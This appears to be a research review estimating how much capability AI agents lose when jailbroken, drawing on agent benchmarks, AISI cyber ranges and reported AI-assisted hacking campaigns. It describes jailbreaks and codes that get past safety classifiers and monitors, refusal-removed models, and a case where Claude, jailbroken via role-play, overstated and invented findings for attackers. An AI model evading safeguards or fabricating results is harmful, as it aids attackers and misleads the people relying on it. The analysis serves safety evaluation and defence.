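The agent kept 60% of its score. By the formula, compounding would be enough to produce this 40% loss over 3.1 independent steps if the agent lost 15% at each step, or over 6.1 if it lost 8%. Results for individual benchmarks give a wider range. Averaged over all 28 jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 without maximum thinking lost 4% on ProtocolQA and 17% on GPQA Diamond, which would imply about three to 11 steps.

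A research task with web searches and several agents probably takes many more turns than that. If the agent had lost 8% at each of 30 turns, it would have kept only 8% of its score. The compounding explanation is still plausible if only a few steps in each task are as demanding as an exam question, because most turns are easy or most mistakes can be fixed.

The formula explains the differences between jailbreaks less well. The tasks were of the same kind throughout, so the implied number of steps should be about the same for every jailbreak. The jailbreak that reduced the agent's performance by 75.6% did not use a code, and jailbreaks without codes generally reduced the stronger Claude models' performance on single questions by less than 10%. If this one was typical, the formula would need more than 13 steps to explain its effect on the agent, compared with three to six for the average.

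Zhu and colleagues suggest a different cause for at least one jailbreak. The strongest known attack on Anthropic's classifiers barely affects answers to single questions but hurt the agent's performance much more, which they attribute to part of the attack overriding the task instructions. An agent that loses track of its task will do badly however well it performs each step, and an attacker could probably fix this by adjusting the attack.

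Under the five coded jailbreaks, the agent also had to work in code throughout the session. It may therefore have lost more capability at each step than it did on a single question. If so, fewer than three steps could account for the total loss.

The scores are also hard to use in the formula, which applies to probabilities of success. A 40% drop in the average score could mean that many more runs failed completely, or that nearly every run produced a somewhat worse answer. If a task had five separate parts, each worth a fifth of the credit, a 40% loss on each part would also lower the total score by 40%, without any compounding.

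The results are therefore consistent with compounding but can't show that it happened. Testers could learn more by giving the same agent versions of a task with two, four, eight and 16 steps, and recording where each run first went wrong. If losses compound, the logarithm of retention would fall in a straight line as steps are added. If the jailbreak disrupts the instructions instead, most of the loss would already appear in the two-step version.

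Zhu and colleagues call the results preliminary for two reasons. First, under the coded jailbreaks, the agent did between a quarter and three quarters of its work in plain language, which a monitor would have flagged. It therefore only partly followed the attack, and might have lost more capability if it had complied fully. Second, they tried only one way of fitting the jailbreaks to an agent, and a more skilled attacker might preserve more of the agent's ability.

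### Why the results differ

AgentHarm and the biology experiment differ in almost every respect, so the gap between their results has several possible causes, the most obvious being task length. If a jailbreak lowers the chance of success at each demanding step by 8%, it lowers the chance of completing a task by 8% when there is one such step and by 39% when there are six.

Task difficulty probably affects the size of the loss too. The biology agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored over 80% on AgentHarm's harmless tasks. But a low baseline doesn't always go with a large loss. Two smaller Llama models scored about 43% on those harmless tasks and 8–9% lower on the harmful ones. They often struggled with the tool-calling format, which is a different kind of difficulty from a hard research problem.

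The jailbreaks were also very different. AgentHarm used a single template in ordinary language, which the agent could mostly ignore once it had started work, while five of the nine jailbreaks in the biology experiment required the agent to keep using a code. AgentHarm's tools also reported many mistakes straight away, whereas an agent that misreads a scientific source may get no error message.

Model generation alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Opus 4.6 is much more capable than any model in AgentHarm, and more capable Claude models lost less on single questions, though the Llama models that Nikolić and colleagues tested did not show this pattern. If anything, Opus 4.6 should have lost less than the older models.

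The simplest way to separate these causes would be to swap parts of the two experiments, for example by trying AgentHarm's jailbreak on the biology tasks. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) offers another useful design. It pauses an agent partway through a task, then resumes it from the same point with either the jailbreak still in its history or harmless text in its place. The tests cover 192 tasks, each with a risky and a harmless version. They measure how safely the agent behaves, but scoring the quality of the harmless continuations under both conditions would show how much an agent's performance drops just from having a jailbreak in its history.

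### Harmful tasks and matched harmless ones

Other agent studies partly support Zhu and colleagues' assumption that capability losses on harmless material carry over to harmful requests. These studies compare harmful tasks with matched harmless ones, mostly without a jailbreak. If agents did worse work whenever a task was harmful, the performance gap between the two kinds of task should remain after excluding refusals.

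*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 52 harmful tasks on a real computer system inside a sealed test environment, and checked the state of the system afterwards. Most runs took no more than ten steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 31 of the tasks, refused 16 and failed at five. On harmless versions of similar difficulty, it refused none and completed 43. It therefore completed 86% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, slightly above the 83% it completed of the harmless versions. These results cover one model with one run per task, but they show no sign that it did worse work on the harmful tasks it attempted.

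Web agents showed the same pattern. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) paired 250 harmful tasks on imitation websites with 250 safe ones. Qwen-2-VL-72B, an open model that refused fewer than 1% of the harmful tasks, completed 26.0% of them and 24.4% of the safe ones. GPT-4o completed 34.4% of the safe tasks and 22.8% of the harmful ones. It refused about 31% of the harmful tasks and completed about 33% of the rest.

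Differences of one or two percentage points mean little in this test. Tur and colleagues found that an agent could complete one task in a pair and fail the other for trivial reasons, such as a product appearing further down a list. One jailbreak they tried also shortened the tasks, and Qwen's success rate rose from 26% to 33%. Since Qwen already refused almost nothing, most of that gain probably came from having fewer steps to get wrong.

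The web tests also show how refusals can accumulate over a task. Human reviewers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs on 150 of the harmful tasks found that it refused 19% immediately and another 45% after starting work. An agent that can refuse at any turn has more chances to do so in a longer task, and a jailbreak has to prevent all of those refusals. An attacker may see the refusals as a capability loss, even if the quality of the work never falls.

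Another group of studies compares ordinary models with versions edited to remove their refusals. This is not a jailbreak in the sense used here, because the agent receives a normal request and has nothing extra to carry from turn to turn. In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), who work for an AI security company, tested edited versions of two open models on cybersecurity tasks. The edited DeepSeek model solved three fewer tasks than the original on a 78-task benchmark and two more on a 120-task one, both differences well within chance. The edited GLM model tied with the original on the smaller benchmark and solved 36 tasks instead of 22 on the larger one. However, when outside providers ran two versions of GLM on the same 120 tasks, the original did better.

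*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from 1,500 runs. A less restricted version of Google's Gemma 4 succeeded at 14.0% of security tasks, compared with 0.7% for the original. It also did better at ordinary programming, so looser safeguards can't fully explain the improvement. An edited Llama model did worse than its original, and a less restricted Qwen model showed no clear advantage.

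Removing refusals permanently therefore has no consistent effect on agents. This fits with the large losses in the biology experiment coming from the jailbreaks themselves, although the edited versions may also differ from the originals in other ways. An attacker who can edit an open model may thus avoid the jailbreak tax entirely, but that model may be less capable than the best closed ones.

### Whether a safety case should count the loss

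Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a meaningful capability loss in safety cases for frontier models, even though their own agent lost 40%. Their main reason is that a strong attacker may lose less capability than average. On 25 harmful biology requests, some elaborate codes got past Anthropic's classifiers 52–92% of the time, but they reduced the model's ability on single questions by about a third. The strongest attack got through at least 92% of the time and reduced that ability by less than 5%. Across 135 variants of this attack, there was no significant relationship between evasion and lost ability.

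The best argument for counting the capability loss is that a safety case should estimate how much harm attackers could do, which depends on the quality of the work they get. In the method that Clymer and colleagues propose, testers already grade jailbroken answers against those of a helpful-only model. If a developer's tests show that every jailbreak that still works makes the agent 40% worse at a dangerous task, treating that agent as fully capable would overstate the risk. The safeguards may also be responsible for the loss. If monitoring blocks the jailbreaks that do little damage to capability and leaves attackers only those that do more, the poorer work is an effect of the monitoring, just as a refusal is an effect of training.

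Zhu and colleagues' rule accommodates this argument by allowing a discount for a tested combination of model, jailbreak and task. If developers have measured a loss properly, it should count. The relevant figure is the smallest loss among the jailbreaks that get past the safeguards, because attackers can choose which one to use. An average loss of 40% would be badly misleading if one of those jailbreaks caused a loss of only 1.7%.

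Retries reduce the value of the discount further. If the biology scores were chances of success, an attacker with three independent attempts would succeed 93% of the time without a jailbreak and 73% with an average one, a relative loss of 22%, compared with 40% for a single attempt. A discount is also valid only until someone finds a jailbreak that reduces capability less, so a developer who uses a discount would have to keep testing after release and withdraw the discount when such a jailbreak is found.

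No published agent test seems to meet these conditions. AgentHarm's tasks are too short and easy. The biology experiment used jailbreaks that nobody had optimised for agents, and a monitor would have flagged its coded runs.

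## Long simulated network attacks and recorded misuse

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks on which people or AI agents can carry out attacks. These attacks are much longer than any of the tests of jailbroken agents. AISI does not seem to have published range results for jailbroken agents. But its results for other agents show how often current models finish a long attack, which is the success rate a jailbreak tax would reduce.

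### The Last Ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the earlier ranges as expert-built networks with weaknesses for the agent to find, arranged in a chain of steps. The agent starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack by itself. The networks have no active defenders and lack the defensive tools that many companies use, and setting off an alert carries no penalty.

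The range with the most published results is The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, so an agent could retry a failed step until they ran out. According to McFadyen and colleagues, however, the software reported only whether the agent had finished the whole attack, so the agent had to work out for itself whether a step had failed.

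Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 it finished the range in three of ten runs and averaged 22 completed steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not finish in any of its ten runs and averaged 16 steps.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. The later version also finished three of ten runs on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version had got stuck in the office part of that network.

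### What the results imply about each step

The product rule can turn these finishing rates into an average success rate per step:

per-step success = (share of runs finished)^(1/32)

Finishing 30% of runs implies a per-step success rate of 96.3%, and finishing 60% implies 98.4%. The agents could retry and repair errors, so the remaining 3.7% and 1.6% include only the steps they never got past.

Ten runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. A model that finishes three runs out of ten could have a true finishing rate from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a success rate of 92% to 98.7% per step. For six out of ten, the range is about 26% to 88%, or 96% to 99.6% per step. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true finishing rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap of three or more runs about 26% of the time.

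The number of steps completed is a check on whether errors really are constant. If each step has the same chance p of success and a run ends at the first unrepaired error, then:

average steps completed = p + p² + … + p³²

At a constant 96.3% success rate per step, runs would average about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. The difference comes from the failed runs. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the other seven must have averaged nearly 18 steps each. At a constant error rate, those seven would have averaged about 12.

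This could be luck, since seven failed runs would get that far on average roughly 6% of the time even if the error rate were constant. But Opus 4.6 also got further in its failed runs than a constant error rate would predict. At a constant rate, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about 22% of its runs, and would have only about a 9% chance of finishing none out of ten.

One likely reason is that the hardest steps come partway through the attack. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a leading open model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The model may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to sustain a long plan, and AISI can't tell which from the number of steps completed.

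The token limit may also contribute. An agent that keeps retrying until its tokens run out tends to stop further along than one that fails at its first mistake, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens. Either way, the hazard rate would rise during the attack. In METR's data, the hazard rate falls instead. Those data combine many tasks of different difficulty, whereas every run on The Last Ones is an attempt at the same task.

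### Applying a jailbreak tax

Suppose a jailbreak removed 2% of the successes at each of the 32 steps. The later version of Mythos Preview would then finish about 31% of its runs instead of 60%, almost the same as the earlier version's 30%. A loss that is hard to detect on single questions would cancel nearly all of the apparent improvement between the two versions.

That calculation depends on the jailbreak affecting every step. If the model fails 40% of its runs because of one hard step, and the other 31 steps are too easy for the jailbreak to harm, a 2% loss on the hard step lowers the finishing rate only from 60% to 59%. The stalls make this case more plausible than it would be if failures were spread evenly. But a jailbreak that disrupts the agent's instructions or makes it work in code could also damage the easy steps, which are most of the steps in the task.

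A more reliable model finishes more often under either of the two simple assumptions about a jailbreak. How much of its success it keeps depends on which one is right:

| Runs finished without a jailbreak | Per-step success | Runs finished if each step loses 2% of its successes | Runs finished if each step's error rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96.3% | 16% | 9% |
| 60% | 98.4% | 31% | 36% |
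| 90% | 99.7% | 47% | 81% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 52% | 98% |

If the jailbreak removes a fixed share of successes, every model's finishing rate falls to 52% of its original level, so the best model is still about three times as likely to finish as the weakest. If the jailbreak instead multiplies errors, the best model's finishing rate barely falls, because its error rate is still close to zero even when doubled.

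Testers could test this by running agents on a cyber range with and without the jailbreak. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 31%, they would need about 44 runs of each. AISI puts the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so the experiment would cost about $7,500. With ten runs of each, as in AISI's published comparisons, testers would usually miss a loss of this size.

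### Zero Energy

By December, AISI had a harder test than The Last Ones. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduced a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in the test equipment cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time.

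AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so these results resemble those of a helpful-only model and don't measure how a jailbroken one would do. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models extra access to internal systems, which put them in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Under the product rule, skipping the first stage removes a factor from the overall success rate. If a model could gain that foothold only half the time, its success rate from outside the network would be at most 50%. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

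Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other ways the test was easier than a real attack. The machines ran automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. The network was small and had no real users, and the goal was narrow. A jailbreak tax would probably matter more against a defender who could end the attack after a mistake.

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty about the true success rate, because a model with a true rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time. The number of steps is also unknown, because a range without a planted route has no fixed list of steps.

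Time and cost may reveal differences that the success rate can't. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had the same success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A jailbreak might likewise make a very capable agent slower without making it fail, for example when an attacker can redo every failed step. A test that counted only successes would then show no jailbreak tax.

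Zero Energy would be a good place to test the two assumptions in the table. If a model normally finishes 99% of runs and the attack takes about 32 steps, a jailbreak that makes 2% of otherwise successful steps fail would cause about six failures in 12 runs, while one that doubles the error rate would usually cause none. Twelve jailbroken runs should be enough to tell these cases apart, for about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

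### Small differences on short tasks

The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is some of the best evidence that models can differ only slightly on short tasks but greatly on long ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested both models on short, separate challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% on simulated network attacks, 100% to 85% on finding and exploiting security flaws, and 52% to 51% on evading detection. On the long Zero Energy challenge, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time it completed a run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

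The product rule predicts something like this. A model that succeeds at 94% of steps would finish 32 in a row 14% of the time, one that succeeds at 85% would do so 0.6% of the time, and one that never failed would always finish. The comparison is loose because Zero Energy's steps are not the same as Irregular's challenges, and because models that score 100% can still have very different levels of ability.

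Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do original security research. If so, it would have failed even if errors hadn't accumulated over routine steps. AISI observed both Astra models doing such research by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. Thesis9 adds that AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

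Irregular had already found with *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of complete attack scenarios, that models often did individual tasks well but failed to put them in order, follow a plan with several branches or fix problems they had caused themselves. A jailbreak could damage these abilities without lowering scores on short challenges. If it instead lowered only those scores, the product rule would overstate the harm to an agent that can recover from its mistakes.

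### Converting the loss into months

Another way to judge a jailbreak tax is to ask how long ordinary progress would take to make up for it. If a jailbreak shortens the horizon, and horizons double at a steady rate, then:

months lost = doubling time × log₂(normal horizon / jailbroken horizon)

Halving the horizon therefore sets a model back by one doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon on hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a separate analysis of other hacking tasks, found a doubling time of about five months for the 50% horizon.

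At the February rate, a jailbreak that halved the horizon would set an attacker back by 4.7 months, and one that cut it by a fifth would set them back by about a month and a half. These figures probably overstate the delay for current models, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the February trend, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster one. If horizons now double every three months, halving the horizon would delay an attacker by only three months.

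The conversion also depends on an assumption about how the jailbreak affects models of different reliability. If the jailbreak doubles a small error rate, it sets any model back by about one doubling time. If it makes 2% of otherwise successful steps fail, the setback at the February rate would be about 1.2 months for a model that gets 90% of steps right, 4.7 months at 98% and 21 months at 99.9%. The 21-month figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that the jailbreak set the best models back the most, while Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models lost less accuracy on single questions.

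AISI measures horizons on separate hacking tasks, not on its ranges, and with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. Experts timed just over a third of the tasks and estimated times for the rest. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. When AISI removed the token limit, the best models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. A delay in months is therefore a rough comparison with past progress and doesn't predict when an attacker will regain the lost ability.

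Equating a jailbreak's capability loss with months of model progress can mislead if taken literally, as Zero Energy illustrates. GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds there, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released about four months earlier, never does. A jailbreak that set GPT-6.2 Astra back by 4.7 months would therefore seem to make it fail every time. But the jailbroken model would still have learned whatever GPT-5.6 Sol had not, and it might only be somewhat less careful in using that knowledge.

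The conversion is more useful for comparing the attacker's options. AISI found that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on hacking. An attacker can remove an open model's safeguards instead of jailbreaking a closed model. If the jailbreak would set the closed model back by more than the open model's lag, the attacker would do better to use the open model. This limits how much protection a developer can get from a large jailbreak tax, even if every jailbreak has one.

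That limit may have moved since AISI made the comparison. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier, but on the ranges it only got as far as one released almost seven months earlier. AISI also warns that open models may not soon repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The wider the gap between open and closed models, the more an attacker gains from jailbreaking a closed one, even if the jailbreak makes it somewhat less capable.

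### An espionage campaign in 2025

Unlike the ranges, real attacks involve defenders, deadlines and people who direct the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a group working for the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

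Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the practical work by itself. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that some security experts doubted this figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much of Claude's work was correct.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Agents catch plausible errors like these less often than explicit ones.

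It isn't clear whether the jailbreak contributed to these errors. The attackers used role-play to get Claude to cooperate, but language models also invent things without being jailbroken. To measure the jailbreak tax, Anthropic would have needed to know how often a helpful-only version made the same false claims in the same situations.

People approved the most important decisions, such as when to move from exploring a network to breaking in. In one example from Anthropic's account, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the review took five to 20 minutes. A skilled attacker can therefore check hours of Claude's work in minutes. The same review would be less useful to a novice who couldn't recognise a false claim.

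Software outside the model also tracked each attack, and Claude kept detailed notes, so the attackers could continue over several days and resume after an interruption without reconstructing what had happened. Because a failure did not have to send them back to the beginning, multiplying success rates across the whole attack would probably exaggerate the effect of a small jailbreak tax. However, if Claude recorded a false finding and nobody checked it, the error could carry over into later work.

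Saved progress can also pass from one model to another. In tests by Sperisen and colleagues, one AI model used what a different model had already achieved on the same system, which saved time and money. An attacker might therefore use a jailbroken model only for the steps that other models can't manage.

Attacking many organisations at once made individual failures less important. If each of 30 attacks had an independent one-in-six chance of success, five would succeed on average. If the jailbreak tax halved that chance, the average would fall to 2.5, but the chance of at least one success would fall only from 99.6% to 93%.

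Anthropic attributes the operation's detection to the fact that the activity was sustained, and it banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. A jailbreak tax could help a defender here even if the attacker repairs every error, because each repeated step adds activity that someone might notice.

### Cases from 2026

Attackers needed less skill in 2026. *Un pirate peu expérimenté se sert d'agents IA Claude et Codex* reports that in June, researchers at the security firm OALABS described an inexperienced hacker who had broken into 14 companies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Fadilpašić (2026) writes in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that the hacker's instructions left nearly all the practical work to the agents. The agents must have filled in many steps that the hacker had not specified.

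Fadilpašić notes that the hacker still left serious gaps in their work. An agent can carry out its part of an attack correctly while the person using it does something that exposes them both. Such errors are unrelated to the jailbreak tax, and a better model would not necessarily prevent them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud and biological misuse. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes one case in which attackers stole the data of about 200 customers of a software provider, with AI agents doing almost all of the work. A single provider may hold data for many customers, so one successful attack can produce many victims, and the figure of 200 doesn't mean that the agents completed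 200 long attacks.

CyberScoop describes another case from the same report, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. It also reports Anthropic's view that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The 2025 campaign had relied on experienced people to check Claude's claims. If newer agents need less checking, they probably make fewer errors or catch more of them, although better software around them could also reduce the need for checking.

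Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 supports the second explanation. It found that the most dangerous users differed from the rest in orchestration, meaning how they organised the models' work, and no longer in technical skill. A well-organised system can divide up a task, save progress and have one agent check another, so an attacker using one would lose less to a jailbreak than someone who gives a single agent the whole task.

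Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that in October, a security researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies over a couple of weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) gives an estimated cost of about $5,000 for the campaign, which is less than $50 per company, even with failed attacks included.

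If a jailbreak halved the success rate of such a campaign, the cost per company would double but stay under $100. This would not deter an attacker who expected to make thousands of dollars from each victim, but it could matter for the least valuable targets. Anthropic has suggested that cheap AI agents make more companies worth attacking. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that makes each success more expensive would leave some of those companies not worth attacking.

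### The missing failures

None of these cases gives a success rate for jailbroken agents. The 14 companies and the 100 websites are counts of successful attacks, and we don't know how many attacks failed. Victims may never notice a failed attack, and researchers and journalists have little reason to write about one. The 2025 campaign is unusual because Anthropic reported roughly how many targets there were and gave some idea of how few attacks succeeded.

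Even a large jailbreak tax would be invisible in a record that contains only successes. In 1,000 single attempts at the running example, about 545 would succeed without the jailbreak and 294 with it. Someone who read only about the successful attacks would see every jailbroken agent complete all 30 steps. The cases therefore show that AI agents can finish long attacks on real targets, but not how many more attacks would have succeeded if the agents had kept their full ability.

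Companies also choose which cases to publish. In a statement quoted by WDBO, Anthropic described those in its September report as "examples of the most notable and novel threat activity", not typical misuse. The company can see only what people do with Claude. Developers have no record of attackers who run open models on private machines, and they don't recognise the records left by attackers who avoid detection.

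Developers could fill part of this gap with the logs they already hold from banned accounts, which include failed attempts as well as successful ones and often the point at which each attempt stopped. If a developer published how many attacks its users started, how many steps each one completed and whether a person stepped in, researchers could compare jailbroken agents in real use with helpful-only agents on a cyber range. They would still have to adjust for differences in how hard the targets were, but they would at least know how often the attackers failed.
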